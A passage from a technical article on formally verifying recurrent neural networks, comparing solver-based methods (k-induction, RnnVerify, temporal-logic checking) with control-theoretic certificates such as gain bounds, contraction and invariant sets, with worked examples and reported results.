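Both a and b start at 0 and inputs are at most 1, so b never exceeds 1. A solver that assumes only b ≤ 1 will still find the state a = 5, b = 0, which satisfies the specification and leads to b = 5. No input history can produce that state, but the formula does not rule it out.

One solution is to add the missing fact, a ≤ 1, to the invariant. *k-induction* often makes this unnecessary by assuming that the specification has already held for several steps in a row. It works as follows:

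1. Set k = 1.
2. Unroll the network for k steps from the initial state, and ask the solver for inputs that violate the specification at any of them. If there are such inputs, they are a genuine counterexample and the procedure stops.
3. Take k + 1 consecutive states, the first of which may be any state at all. Require the specification to hold in the first k and to fail in the last. If the solver reports that this is impossible, the specification holds for all time.
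4. Otherwise, increase k by 1 and return to step 2.

For the two-neuron network, the procedure succeeds at k = 2. In the second state, a comes from an input, so it is at most 1, and therefore b in the third state is also at most 1.

k-induction cannot prove some true specifications for any k. The unit h' = ReLU(2h) stays at 0 if it starts there, so h never exceeds 1. But for every k, the induction step fails, because doubling from 2^(1−k) gives k states that satisfy the specification, ending at 1, and then 2, which violates it. The invariant h = 0 proves the same bound by ordinary induction (k = 1). So k-induction reduces the need for a good invariant but doesn't remove it.

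In a closed loop, even checking a given invariant can be difficult. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) reports that state-of-the-art tools cannot, in practice, check that the invariant still holds after one step. General-purpose methods struggle with the size and nonlinearity of the network, while specialised network verifiers can't handle the environment. The paper therefore splits the check in two, using an intermediate condition called a bridge. A network verifier checks that the invariant and the network's action together imply the bridge, and a general-purpose tool checks that the bridge and the environment's response imply the invariant at the next step.

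To verify "always" specifications, Hosseini and Lomuscio collect every action the agent could take while the environment is in the safe set, whatever the agent remembers, and check that none leads out of the set. If the check succeeds, the specification holds for runs of any length. If it fails, the system may still be safe, because the check includes pairs of memory and environment state that may never occur together.

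### RnnVerify and the summing unit

These methods must be given an invariant. RnnVerify, a tool by Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, searches for one automatically. It also lets the invariant change with time, which makes it possible to reason about networks whose state has no fixed bound.

The running example in their paper is the *summing unit*,

h' = ReLU(h + u),  y = h,

which starts at 0 and receives inputs between −3 and 3. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. If the input is always 3, the state grows forever, so no bounded invariant set exists. No finite incremental gain exists either: if one copy receives a single 1 followed by zeros and another receives only zeros, their outputs differ by 1 forever. The certificates of the previous section therefore have nothing to offer here, but one can still ask whether the output stays below 16 for the first five steps.

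Jacoby and colleagues turn the unit into a feed-forward "snapshot" network. They replace its memory with an ordinary input m and add another input t for the number of the current step. The snapshot describes any one step of the run, and it has only one node more than the original. Without further limits m could be anything, so the tool needs an invariant to restrict it. In this example the invariant is

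m ≤ 3(t − 1),

where m is the memory at the start of step t. At the first step the memory is 0, and so is 3(t − 1), which settles the base case. For the step case, suppose that m ≤ 3(t − 1). Since u is at most 3, the new state is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is exactly the limit that the invariant sets for step t + 1. To prove the specification, the tool asks whether the snapshot can give an output of 16 or more with t between 1 and 5. The largest possible value is 3 × 4 + 3 = 15, so the answer is no.

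RnnVerify passes the step case and the final question to Marabou, a solver for feed-forward networks. The horizon appears in these queries only as a range for t, so a claim that the output stays below 1,501 for 500 steps would lead to queries of the same size as a claim about fewer steps.

To find the 3, the tool uses the template m ≤ α(t − 1) and searches for α by repeated halving. An α that fails the step case is too small, because the memory can outgrow the limit. An α that passes but doesn't prove the specification is too large. If the search starts with the range from −16 to 16, it goes like this:

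| α | Passes the step case? | Largest output allowed at step 5 | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | – | tries a larger α |
| 8 | yes | 35 | tries a smaller α |
| 4 | yes | 19 | tries a smaller α |
| 2 | no | – | tries a larger α |
| 3 | yes | 15 | reports a proof |

Any α from 3 up to, but not including, 3.25 would have worked. If the specification had required an output below 15, it would have been false, because five inputs of 3 give 15, and the search would have failed. The search can also fail when the specification is true but the template is too crude. RnnVerify can't distinguish the two cases, because an apparent violation may use an unreachable value of m.

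With several neurons in a recurrent layer, the limits depend on one another. Suppose a neuron adds its own memory, a neighbour's memory and an input of at most 3. If the neighbour's memory is always 0, the limit 8(t − 1) passes the step case for the first neuron. If the neighbour's limit rises to 2(t − 1), the sum can reach 10(t − 1) + 3, which is more than 8t from the fourth step on, so the first neuron's limit fails the step case. RnnVerify therefore has a MILP solver choose all the α's for a layer together, minimizing the total gap between upper and lower limits. If the resulting invariant is too weak to prove the specification, the tool adds constraints that force tighter limits and solves again.

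Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons. Each had one or two recurrent layers of two to eight neurons, followed by five ordinary layers. Around each of 25 inputs, they asked whether changes of at most 0.01 per component could lift the second-ranked speaker above the first, for every horizon from 2 to 20 steps. The tool proved this impossible in 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%) and left the other 931 undecided. These proofs don't rule out a switch to the third-ranked speaker, because the query concerns only the top two.

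RnnVerify's success rate fell at longer horizons. The limits grow in proportion to t, but the actual values in these networks mostly stop growing. For the network with one recurrent layer of eight neurons, RnnVerify proved all 25 cases at two steps, five at three steps, and two at each longer horizon.

### Invariants with more detailed shapes

Limiting each neuron's value separately defines a box, which can include states the network cannot reach. Zhang and colleagues exclude more of these states by using polytopes, regions whose flat faces can lie at any angle. They trained a ReLU network with seven recurrent neurons on a neuroscience task in which a subject watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right. The network runs for 110 steps: ten before the dots appear, 50 while they move, and 50 for the response.

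One of their specifications requires that if the evidence always points the same way and its strength stays in a given range, the network chooses that direction and holds the choice for the last ten steps. Another requires that one strong burst of contrary evidence not reverse the choice. The second tests a disputed hypothesis about decision-making. Some theories hold that subjects add up the evidence over time, while others allow a single burst to trigger a decision. A researcher can state the hypothesis directly in a specification, whereas a bound on the network's overall sensitivity would address it only indirectly.

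To find an invariant, the tool takes a polytope of possible states and computes where one step sends it. If the result lies inside the original polytope, that polytope is an invariant for the current phase of the task. If not, the tool moves the faces outward until the polytope contains the new states, then tries again. It stops when it finds an invariant or when the polytope reaches unsafe states.

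On the first specification, Zhang and colleagues tried 30 ranges of evidence with a limit of 100 minutes each. The specification was false for three of the ranges and true for the rest. Their invariant method settled 27 of the 30, compared with 23 when they propagated polytopes without looking for invariants. It failed on the other three because the number of faces rose to around 100,000 within 15 steps. NNV, an existing verification tool that represents sets differently, settled those three in half a second each but settled only 19 of the 30 in its exact mode. On 48 questions about contrary bursts, the invariant method settled 23 and NNV settled 29, so neither way of representing sets is consistently better.

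Zhang and colleagues also note that numerical error in the underlying software can affect their results, though they consider this error insignificant. Spacer, a model checker, avoids the problem by using exact arithmetic, but it took more than 20 hours on variants of the first specification.

### Specifications in temporal logic

An invariant proves that something bad never happens, but many requirements have a different form, such as that a robot eventually reaches its charger or that an alarm sounds until someone resets it. Hosseini and colleagues accept any specification in linear temporal logic whose basic statements are linear inequalities about the environment, and the system may contain several agents. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has operators for "at the next step", "always", "eventually" and "until". It also has "release", which requires φ to hold up to and including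 the moment when ψ first holds, or forever if ψ never does. Users can nest these operators, for example to require that a robot eventually reach a landmark and then always stay there.

If a specification covers a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can always decide it. Hosseini and colleagues rewrite it as a finite combination of statements of the form "after i steps, this inequality holds" and give each one to a MILP solver. No algorithm can decide every specification that has no time limit, so for these they combine three procedures that may return "unknown".

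*Bounded path checking* examines the first k steps of each path. It proves "eventually φ" if φ occurs within k steps on every path, and it refutes "always φ" if φ fails within k steps on some path.

*Lasso search* looks for a path that returns to an earlier state. For example, one might claim that the summing unit's output eventually reaches 2, whatever the inputs. The inputs 1 and −1 take the state from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Repeating them forever gives an infinite path that never reaches 2, so this two-step loop refutes the claim even though the claim sets no time limit.

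The third procedure uses invariants, which can refute an "eventually" claim when no path repeats. Suppose the fading unit's input is fixed at 1. Its state then rises at every step, so it never repeats and there is no lasso to find. But "always below 2" passes the same one-step check as the interval from 0 to 2 did, which refutes the claim that the state eventually reaches 2.

The published table of what each procedure can do comes to this:

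| Specification | Procedures that can prove it | Procedures that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | invariants | bounded paths |
| eventually φ | bounded paths | lassos, invariants |
| ψ until φ | bounded paths | bounded paths, lassos, invariants |
| ψ releases φ | bounded paths, invariants | bounded paths, lassos |

An entry means that the procedure works for some specifications of that form, and it may still return "unknown" for others.

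The published lasso algorithm has a flaw. It computes the set of states reachable at each step without satisfying φ and reports a lasso whenever two of these sets overlap, but an overlap doesn't imply that any single path repeats. For example, if the summing unit's inputs lie between 1 and 2, the state 2 is reachable after one step and also after two, so the algorithm would report that the output may never reach 10. But the output grows by at least 1 at every step, so it always reaches 10. A simple fix is to use a MILP that requires a path's state at step t to equal that same path's state at an earlier step.

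Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants from two directions. The search for the *minimal* invariant starts with the initial states and adds whatever is reachable after one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. The search for the *maximal* invariant starts with every state, reachable or not, and follows them forward until every remaining state satisfies the specification.

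Suppose the fading unit's state space is the interval from 0 to 10, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 2.1. The minimal search never finishes, because the largest reachable state keeps rising towards 2. In the maximal search, the upper limit falls from 10 to 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and then 2.0625, so the proof is complete after seven steps. With a limit of exactly 2 in the specification, neither search would finish. Ordinary induction proves both versions in one step, because we can assume that the current state satisfies the specification.

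### Results on the cart-pole and the pendulum

Hosseini and colleagues tested these procedures on recurrent networks that control standard simulated machines. The machines' equations involve trigonometric functions, which the researchers replaced with piecewise-linear approximations, so the results apply to the approximate machines. Each run had a limit of 10,000 seconds.

In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The specification is that the pole's angle stays within a given limit and the cart stays within 1 unit of the centre. The researchers tried angle limits of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees and searched to a depth of at most nine steps.

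- **One recurrent layer of 16 neurons:** the tool refuted all four specifications within three seconds each.
- **Two recurrent layers of 16 neurons:** it proved all four, in 12 seconds or less.
- **One recurrent layer of 32 neurons:** it proved the 4.5-degree specification in 41 seconds and ran out of time at 6 and 18 degrees. At 9 degrees, it stopped at depth eight after 7,571 seconds without finding an invariant.

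The results for the 32-neuron network are odd. A pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 18 degrees, so the first proof should settle all four specifications.

Three of the proofs for the two-layer network use a maximal invariant found at depth one. The published algorithm can stop the search there only if every state in the state space satisfies the specification. But the cart's track extends 4.8 units to each side of the centre, and the specification allows only 1. Presumably the experiments used a smaller state space than the one described.

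In the pendulum task, the controller has to swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. The specification requires the free end to eventually reach a height of at least 1 − ε, with ε set to 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 or 0.01. The maximum depth was 20 steps, and bound propagation alone settled none of the cases.

The smallest network, with ten recurrent neurons, performed worst of the three, and its four runs took between 32 and 183 seconds. The runs for a network with 20 neurons took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds, and three of the four went to the full depth of 20, where the search returns "unknown" if it hasn't reached a verdict. For a network with two layers of ten neurons, one run finished after 8,626 seconds and the other three timed out. Any refutation in this experiment is reliable only if the program checked that a single path repeats, which the published lasso algorithm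 doesn't do.

### What tanh and sigmoid change

Every network so far has used ReLU, which is piecewise linear. Tanh and sigmoid are curved, so no finite set of linear constraints describes them exactly. LSTMs add another difficulty because their gates multiply variables together. Jacoby and colleagues leave LSTMs to future work. Hosseini and colleagues say their formulation can accommodate LSTMs, but they assume throughout that the system is piecewise linear or has a piecewise linear approximation.

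Exact verification may even be impossible for curved activations. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, study networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. They prove that an algorithm can decide every verification question about such networks if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Tarski posed the problem about real numbers in the 1950s, and it was still open when they wrote. They also knew of no verification algorithm for networks with smooth activations that was guaranteed to finish with a correct answer. The result concerns feed-forward networks, so the difficulty remains even when a recurrent network is unrolled to a fixed horizon.

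Verifiers can handle the curve in one of two ways. They can enclose it between straight lines, which keeps proofs sound but may produce false counterexamples. Running a counterexample through the real network shows whether it is genuine. Or they can allow a tolerance, so that the user asks whether the largest output is at least −ε, for some small positive ε, instead of at least 0. Isac and colleagues explain that the question with a tolerance is NP-complete, like exact verification of ReLU networks.

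An approximation of tanh is often good enough. For example, once the state of the *latch unit*, h' = tanh(3h + u) with inputs between −1 and 1, reaches at least 0.9, it never falls below 0.9, because the next state is at least tanh(3 × 0.9 − 1) = tanh(1.7), which is about 0.935. A solver can prove this with any enclosure that places tanh(1.7) above 0.9. For a larger threshold c, the same argument works as long as tanh(3c − 1) is at least c, which holds until c passes a value near 0.952. As c approaches that value, the solver has to enclose tanh more precisely, and a fixed enclosure eventually becomes too loose to settle the question.

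## Which properties each can express

Certificates and solvers differ in what they can state as well as in what they can prove. An engineer who wants a bound on sensitivity can read it straight off an LMI. One who wants to know whether a controller responds to an alarm in time can't put the question to that LMI at all. Other properties are within reach only through a translation, an extra argument that derives the wanted claim from one that the method can handle. Six common kinds of property divide like this:

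| Property | Certificate | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity over all inputs and lengths | directly, as an incremental gain | by translation, as a one-step query about a proposed storage function |
| Convergence from different starting states | directly, as contraction | by translation, as a one-step query about a proposed distance |
| Output threshold at a given step | by translation, from an invariant set or from one known run plus a gain bound | directly |
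| Unchanged label under small input changes | by translation, from a gain bound and the gap between scores | directly, for one input sequence and one horizon |
| Conditional or ordered requirement | not with an LMI on differences; other certificates need a separate proof rule for each kind | directly at a fixed horizon, otherwise with an invariant |
| Existence of a violation | no, apart from special solutions of a dual LMI | directly |

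### Claims about one run and claims about two

Most solver specifications describe a single run. A formula in the temporal logic of Hosseini and colleagues can require a cart to stay near the centre of its track, but it can't compare the cart's path with the path it would have taken under slightly different conditions, a comparison that sensitivity and convergence properties require.

To compare two runs of a network, a solver-based verifier can encode the network twice, with separate variables for each copy, and treat the pair as one larger system. "Two input sequences that differ by at most 0.01 never drive the outputs more than 0.1 apart within 20 steps" is then an ordinary specification. The pair has twice as many ReLUs as the original network. A MILP with linear constraints can encode the largest gap at any single step, but not the sums of squares in a gain bound.

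Certificates can express other comparisons that would be hard to write as a solver specification. Revay and colleagues build networks that are incrementally passive, which means that output differences point the same way as input differences when summed over time. Roboticists use passivity to guarantee stable contact between a robot and its surroundings. Revay and colleagues also show how to make a gain bound depend on frequency by placing one filter before the network and another after it. This is useful for a model that should react to slow changes and ignore fast ones.

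A proof about differences between runs does not establish where the output actually is. Subtracting one copy from the other removed the bias b from the argument, so adding 100 to every output would leave the certificate unchanged. Getting a threshold from a sensitivity bound therefore requires a known run to measure from. Suppose the inputs of the fading unit, h' = ReLU(0.5h + u), stay within 0.1 of 0.5. A simulation with every input at 0.5 gives an output of 0.969 after five steps, and the output can differ from this by less than twice the largest input change, so it stays below 1.169. This single simulation and bound come close to the true maximum of 1.1625, which a solver would find exactly.

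### From a gain bound to an unchanged label

Suppose a network computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score at the last step. Let m be the gap between the top two scores on some input sequence. How much can the inputs change before the network chooses a different class?

A change Δy in the scores alters the difference between any two of them by at most √2|Δy|. The worst case is that one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. An incremental gain of γ limits |Δy| at the last step to γ times the norm of the whole input change, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squares over all entries and steps. The label therefore cannot change while the norm of the input change is below

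m/(√2 γ).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves this bound for feed-forward networks, with a Lipschitz constant in place of γ. The bound also applies to a recurrent network with a fixed horizon, because such a network is a function from one long input vector to the scores.

If a network receives 40 inputs per step for 20 steps, and each of the 800 entries can change by up to 0.01, the norm of the change is at most 0.01 × √800, or about 0.283. With γ = 5, the gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2 × 5 × 0.283 = 2.0, so any sequence whose top two scores are more than 2.0 apart keeps its label.

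With a solver, the user can state the same property directly. Marzari and Marchesini describe the usual encoding, in which an extra linear layer computes a margin and the verifier checks that it stays positive for every allowed input. With ten classes, the specification combines nine such margins, one for each rival class. Each result holds for one input sequence, so a new sequence needs a new query. The gain bound needs only one proof, after which the user runs the network on each new sequence, reads off m and divides.

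The certified distance depends on both the margin m and the sensitivity γ. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in sensitivity bounds, notes that a large margin implies nothing about robustness unless the sensitivity is also known. In an ordinary network, a tiny change to the input may eliminate a large margin. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises both m and γ tenfold but leaves the certified distance unchanged. If training limits the sensitivity but does not separate the scores, the certificates are correct but the certified distances are close to zero, so the training objective must also reward large margins.

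This bound becomes looser as sequences get longer, and better training can't prevent that. If every entry may change by 0.01, the norm of the total change grows with the square root of the number of steps. The bound on the change in the score gap is 2.0 after 20 steps, 4.0 after 80 and 20 after 2,000, so a gap of 2.5 can be certified for at most 31 steps. The fading unit shows that this growth may not reflect the network's actual behavior. If two input sequences differ by at most 0.1 at each step, the unit's outputs differ by less than 0.2 at any length, but its energy gain of 2 gives a limit of 2 × 0.1 × √100 = 2 after 100 steps. The energy bound allows the whole output difference to occur at the last step, which is impossible for this unit because the effects of most earlier inputs have faded by then.

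A *peak-to-peak* bound avoids the problem by comparing the largest output difference at any step with the largest input difference at any step. The proof uses a storage function that discounts the past. For the fading unit, let a be the gap between the two states, a' the next gap and b the gap between the inputs. Then

a'² ≤ (0.5a + b)² ≤ 0.5a² + 2b²,

because the right side exceeds the middle by (0.5a − b)². If b is never larger than d and the two copies start together, repeating the inequality gives a² ≤ 2d²(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), which stays below 4d². So the gap stays below 2d however long the sequence is. An energy bound adds up the input differences with equal weight, and the sum grows with every step. Here each step halves the weight of everything before it, and the sum converges.

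*Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (2025) turns the same idea into an LMI. It rescales the signals at each step by a power of some ρ below 1, so old inputs count for less, and bounds the peak output using either the peak or the total energy of the input. *Robust peak-to-peak gain analysis using integral quadratic constraints* (2022) bounds the peak-to-peak gain of a linear system in feedback with an uncertain component. A recurrent network takes this form once the analyst replaces its activations with constraints. These results bound the size of an output, but the argument also works for the gap between two outputs if the constraints on the activations hold for differences, as the slope condition does.

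In the classifier, the input change at a single step has a norm of at most 0.01 × √40, or 0.063. A peak-to-peak gain of 20 would limit the change in the score gap to 1.79 at every sequence length. Although this gain is four times the energy gain of 5, it gives a tighter bound for sequences longer than 16 steps.

A related property, incremental input-to-state stability, also covers trajectories that start from different states. It bounds the distance between two trajectories by a term that decays over time plus a term that depends on the largest input difference. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) gives an LMI test for this property that applies to a broad class of recurrent networks.

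### From a proposed distance to a solver query

Conversely, a solver can check a control-theoretic claim. Suppose the claim is that each step shrinks some measure of distance between two hidden states to at most 0.7 times its previous value. The solver looks for two states and one shared input that violate this. If the solver proves there are none, the distance after t steps is at most 0.7ᵗ times the original distance, so a one-step query is enough to prove contraction over any number of steps. A solver can check a proposed storage function in the same way, except that the two copies of the network receive different inputs and the solver looks for a violation of the one-step inequality that defines the gain.

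Here is a network with two neurons:

a' = ReLU(0.5a + 2b),  b' = ReLU(0.5b + u).

It starts at zero and its inputs lie between −1 and 1, so a stays between 0 and 8 and b between 0 and 2. An obvious distance to try is |Δa| + |Δb|. The solver might return the states (0, 0) and (0, 1) with an input of 0. One step takes them to (0, 0) and (2, 0.5), and their distance rises from 1 to 2.5. The trouble is that a difference in b becomes a larger difference in a one step later, so the distance should count b more heavily. With |Δa| + 10|Δb|, the distance after a step is at most

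0.5|Δa| + 2|Δb| + 5|Δb| = 0.5|Δa| + 7|Δb|,

which is at most 0.7 times the old distance. The solver now finds no violation, and the network is contracting. Absolute values are piecewise linear, so a MILP solver can handle this query exactly.

The solver works with the actual activation function instead of a quadratic constraint, and it can restrict the query to states that the network can't leave. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, take advantage of this by letting the measure of distance vary from place to place. A neural network supplies a positive definite matrix M(x) for each state x. If f gives the next state, the condition to check is

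(f(x + δ) − f(x))ᵀM(f(x))(f(x + δ) − f(x)) ≤ ρ²δᵀM(x)δ

for some ρ below 1. Earlier conditions required the derivative of f, which a ReLU lacks at zero, and asked the verifier to check matrix inequalities. This one compares two numbers.

It is enough to check small δ, because a path connects any two distant states, and if each short piece of the path shrinks, the whole path does too. This argument requires a connected region that the system never leaves, so Li and colleagues first use a Lyapunov function to prove that a region is invariant. They then train M on violations found by gradient search and pass the trained M to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that encloses functions between linear bounds and splits the region wherever the bounds are too loose.

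They tried this on four systems with two state variables each. The percentages are the shares of the starting region for which they proved contraction:

| System | Learned distance | One fixed matrix | Time to verify the learned distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 seconds |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 seconds |
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 seconds |
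| Pendulum with a neural controller | 88.6% | none | 5.8 hours |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the learned distance, because the fixed matrix came from a Lyapunov function and not from a search for the best matrix. Still, the pendulum result is a contraction proof for a loop containing a neural network, obtained without derivatives or an LMI.

α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but the natural region for a certificate is usually a rounded set such as V(x) < ρ, where V is a Lyapunov function and ρ now denotes a level of V. Checking the condition on a surrounding box tends to fail even when the certificate is valid. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the verifier prove that each point of the box either satisfies the condition or lies outside the set.

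Their tutorial does the same for invariant sets under disturbances. If each step satisfies V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(state) + v, where v bounds the effect of the disturbance, then the set where V is at most v/κ is invariant. For the fading unit, V = h, κ = 0.5 and v = 1 again give the interval from 0 to 2.

### Memory and the latch unit

Some networks have a job that contraction forbids. The latch unit,

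h' = tanh(3h + u),  y = h,

starts at 0 and, if every input is 0, remains there. A single input of 1 followed by zeros produces the states 0.762, 0.979 and 0.994, and the unit then settles at 0.995 for good. The two input sequences differ at one step, by 1, but the outputs differ by almost 1 forever. The total energy of the output difference grows without limit, so the unit has no finite incremental gain. A peak-to-peak bound doesn't help either. An input of 0.001 leads to the same final state, because the state roughly triples at each step while it is small, and the ratio of output change to input change can be as large as one likes.

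This unit can store one bit. Because a state of at least 0.9 never falls below 0.9 while the inputs have size at most 1, the set "h at least 0.9" is invariant. By symmetry, so is "h at most −0.9". Together, these invariants prove that the unit keeps its bit for any sequence of such inputs, however long.

The two invariant sets also prove that the unit isn't contracting. If one copy of the unit starts in each set and both receive the same inputs, their states stay at least 1.8 apart forever, whereas contraction would bring them together. The same argument applies to any network with two invariant sets that lie some distance apart under the same inputs. Invariant sets can therefore describe permanent memory, but contraction rules it out, so a contracting network cannot implement a latch of any kind. It can still remember for a long time, but the memory fades. For example, a difference between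 states that shrinks by 1% per step halves in about 69 steps.

Larger inputs can rewrite the bit. At a state of 0.995, one input of −4 takes the unit to −0.768, and with zero input afterwards it settles at −0.995. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) proves that, in a family of units that includes this one, a unit has one stable state if the weight on its own state is at most 1, and two stable states for a limited range of inputs around zero if the weight is greater than 1. For the latch unit, whose weight is 3, that range is about −1.30 to 1.30. At a constant input of −1.30, the upper stable state is about 0.816, where the slope of tanh(3h + u) reaches 1, and any stronger negative input eliminates it.

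*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), which studies memory in neural circuits, describes the same arrangement as two basins of attraction, regions from which every state moves towards one resting point. The system can store a decision indefinitely by staying in one basin, while forgetting small disturbances within it. So an incremental proof might work inside one basin even though none exists for the whole unit. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) covers networks with changing inputs. Its echo index counts the separate stable responses that a network can have to one input sequence, and is always one for a contracting network.

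### Conditions and order

Suppose the latch unit must respond to an alarm, where an input of 1 is the alarm and an output of at least 0.9 is the response. The specification is "if the alarm input occurs twice, respond within three steps of the second alarm". A gain bound cannot express that the alarm occurs twice, or whether an alarm comes before or after some event.

At a fixed horizon, a solver can check the specification without reformulating it, by searching for two alarm steps followed by three steps without a response. For inputs between −1 and 1, it could return the counterexample −1, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The two negative inputs set the latch to its lower value, and the alarms are too weak to reset it. The output is −0.955 after the second alarm and then moves back towards −0.995.

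The engineer might reply that negative inputs never occur in practice and add this to the specification. To prove the new version for all time, one can attach a counter that records whether there have been zero, one, or at least two alarms. The following invariant then works:

- with no alarm so far, h is at least 0;
- after one alarm, h is at least 0.76;
- after two or more, h is at least 0.9.

Each line follows from one step of the unit. If an alarm arrives when the state is at least 0, the next state is at least tanh(1), or about 0.762. A second alarm then raises the state to at least tanh(3.28), or about 0.997, so the unit responds at once. Between alarms, if the state is at least 0.76, any nonnegative input keeps it above 0.76, and the same holds for 0.9. Adding the counter turns a requirement about order into an ordinary invariant of a slightly larger system. In a one-step query, each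 line becomes an "or" statement, such as "the counter is not at 1, or h is at least 0.76", and both SMT solvers and α,β-CROWN accept such specifications.

Certificates in a wider sense can handle such requirements too. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a certificate as a function of the state that satisfies a *proof rule*, a set of conditions chosen to imply the specification. A Lyapunov function is one example. Another is the ranking function, which computer scientists use to prove that a program terminates. Its value decreases at every step until the program stops. A ranking function can also prove that a network responds in time. For the summing unit with inputs between 1 and 2, the ranking function 10 − h proves that the output reaches 10 within ten steps.

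Abate lists proof rules for reaching a target while avoiding danger and for much more general temporal specifications, including ones about systems with random behaviour. The method trains a neural network on sample runs to serve as the certificate, then uses an SMT solver to check it on all states. Certificates in general can therefore express more than an LMI, which is limited by its form, a quadratic inequality about differences. But each kind of specification needs its own rule, and somebody has to find a function that satisfies that rule.

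### What a failed proof means

An LMI is infeasible when no choice of matrix P and weights satisfies it, but the network may still be stable. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states and five ReLUs. An LMI based on a well-known set of constraints for activation functions is infeasible for this system. With a more precise description of the ReLU, the LMI becomes feasible and proves the same system stable.

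A solver's counterexample refutes the claim in the query. If the query describes real runs from the real starting state, the counterexample shows a fault in the network. If the query tests a proposed invariant or distance, the counterexample shows only that the proposal fails. For example, the distance |Δa| + |Δb| failed for a network that was contracting. A verifier that runs out of time neither proves nor refutes the claim. α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample with gradient descent, tries to prove the property only if that search fails, and returns "unknown" when its time limit expires.

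Control-theoretic claims can also have counterexamples, though some are easier to show than others. If a network's gain exceeds 5, some pair of finite input sequences demonstrates it, and anyone can replay them. Contraction is harder to refute because its definition allows any constant K, so two copies that are still far apart after 1,000 steps might yet converge. A loop in which the copies stay apart does disprove contraction. For example, the two copies of h' = ReLU(−3h + u) swap places forever under a constant input of 1.

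In some cases the failed LMI itself leads to a violation. Every LMI of this kind has a *dual*, a second semidefinite problem that has a solution exactly when the original has none. Nishinaka and colleagues study the dual for continuous-time ReLU networks, where the unknown is a matrix H. If H has rank one, it is the outer product of a vector with itself, and the vector consists of a state followed by the outputs of the ReLUs. The dual's constraints ensure that these are the true outputs at that state, and that the state either stays where it is or moves directly away from the origin, so the system isn't stable.

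In one of their examples, again with two states and five ReLUs, the method returns the state (−0.628, −0.778). Only the second ReLU is active there, and substituting its output into the equations shows that the state grows at a rate of 0.1037 times its size. It keeps its direction and doubles about every 6.7 units of time. This counterexample is as valid as one from an SMT solver. If H has a higher rank, it may not correspond to any single state, and the method reaches no conclusion. Nishinaka and colleagues therefore construct a series of larger dual problems that are more likely to reveal an instability.

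*Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno et al., 2025) gives a similar result for discrete-time systems and the class of all activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1. When a dual solution has rank one and satisfies a sign condition, it provides an activation function in this class and a nonzero state at which the system stays fixed. This refutes the claim that the system is stable for every activation function in the class, but the function found may not be the one the network uses.

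The single neuron h' = tanh(h) shows the difference. Its state always converges to 0, although slowly. The LMI is infeasible because the class of activations it covers also contains the ReLU, and with h' = ReLU(h) every positive state stays where it is. The dual has a rank-one solution with the state at 1 and an activation that maps 1 to 1. This is a true counterexample for the ReLU neuron but not for the tanh neuron, because tanh maps 1 to 0.762. An engineer who gets such a result should first check whether the network's own activation passes through the points the dual solution requires. Even if it does, the result concerns a network without inputs, and neither dual method produces a pair of input sequences that violates a gain bound.

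## How much each method loses to approximation

The neuron h' = tanh(h) is stable, but its LMI has no solution because the same LMI must also cover h' = ReLU(h). A certificate can lose accuracy because a quadratic constraint replaces the activation function, as here, because the storage function has to be quadratic, or because the claim covers inputs that never occur. A solver that encodes the ReLU exactly loses nothing at a fixed horizon, but bound propagation and invariant templates add their own losses. Small examples can isolate each loss and show its size.

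### One network, eight gain bounds

Vahedi Noori and colleagues measured the loss from quadratic constraints on a network with two ReLU neurons. Its state has four components, each a leaky sum of one neuron's past outputs:

p' = 0.98p + w₁,  q' = 0.92q + w₂,  r' = 0.97r + w₁,  s' = 0.91s + w₂.

The neurons receive v₁ = −0.13p + 0.21q + d₁ and v₂ = −0.3r − 0.1s + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the inputs, and they return w₁ = ReLU(v₁) and w₂ = ReLU(v₂). The output is w₁. The gain in this experiment compares the total energy of the output with that of the input when the network starts at zero. It concerns one trajectory at a time, so it isn't an incremental gain. The upper bounds depend on which constraints the LMI contains and how many consecutive steps the constraints connect:

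| Constraints on the activation | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope between 0 and 1 | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Specific to ReLU | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

The bound of 14.22 uses the slope condition in a fairly strong form. Both neurons apply the same function, so their inputs and outputs give two points on one graph, and the line through those points also has a slope between 0 and 1. This adds

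(w₁ − w₂)((v₁ − w₁) − (v₂ − w₂)) ≥ 0

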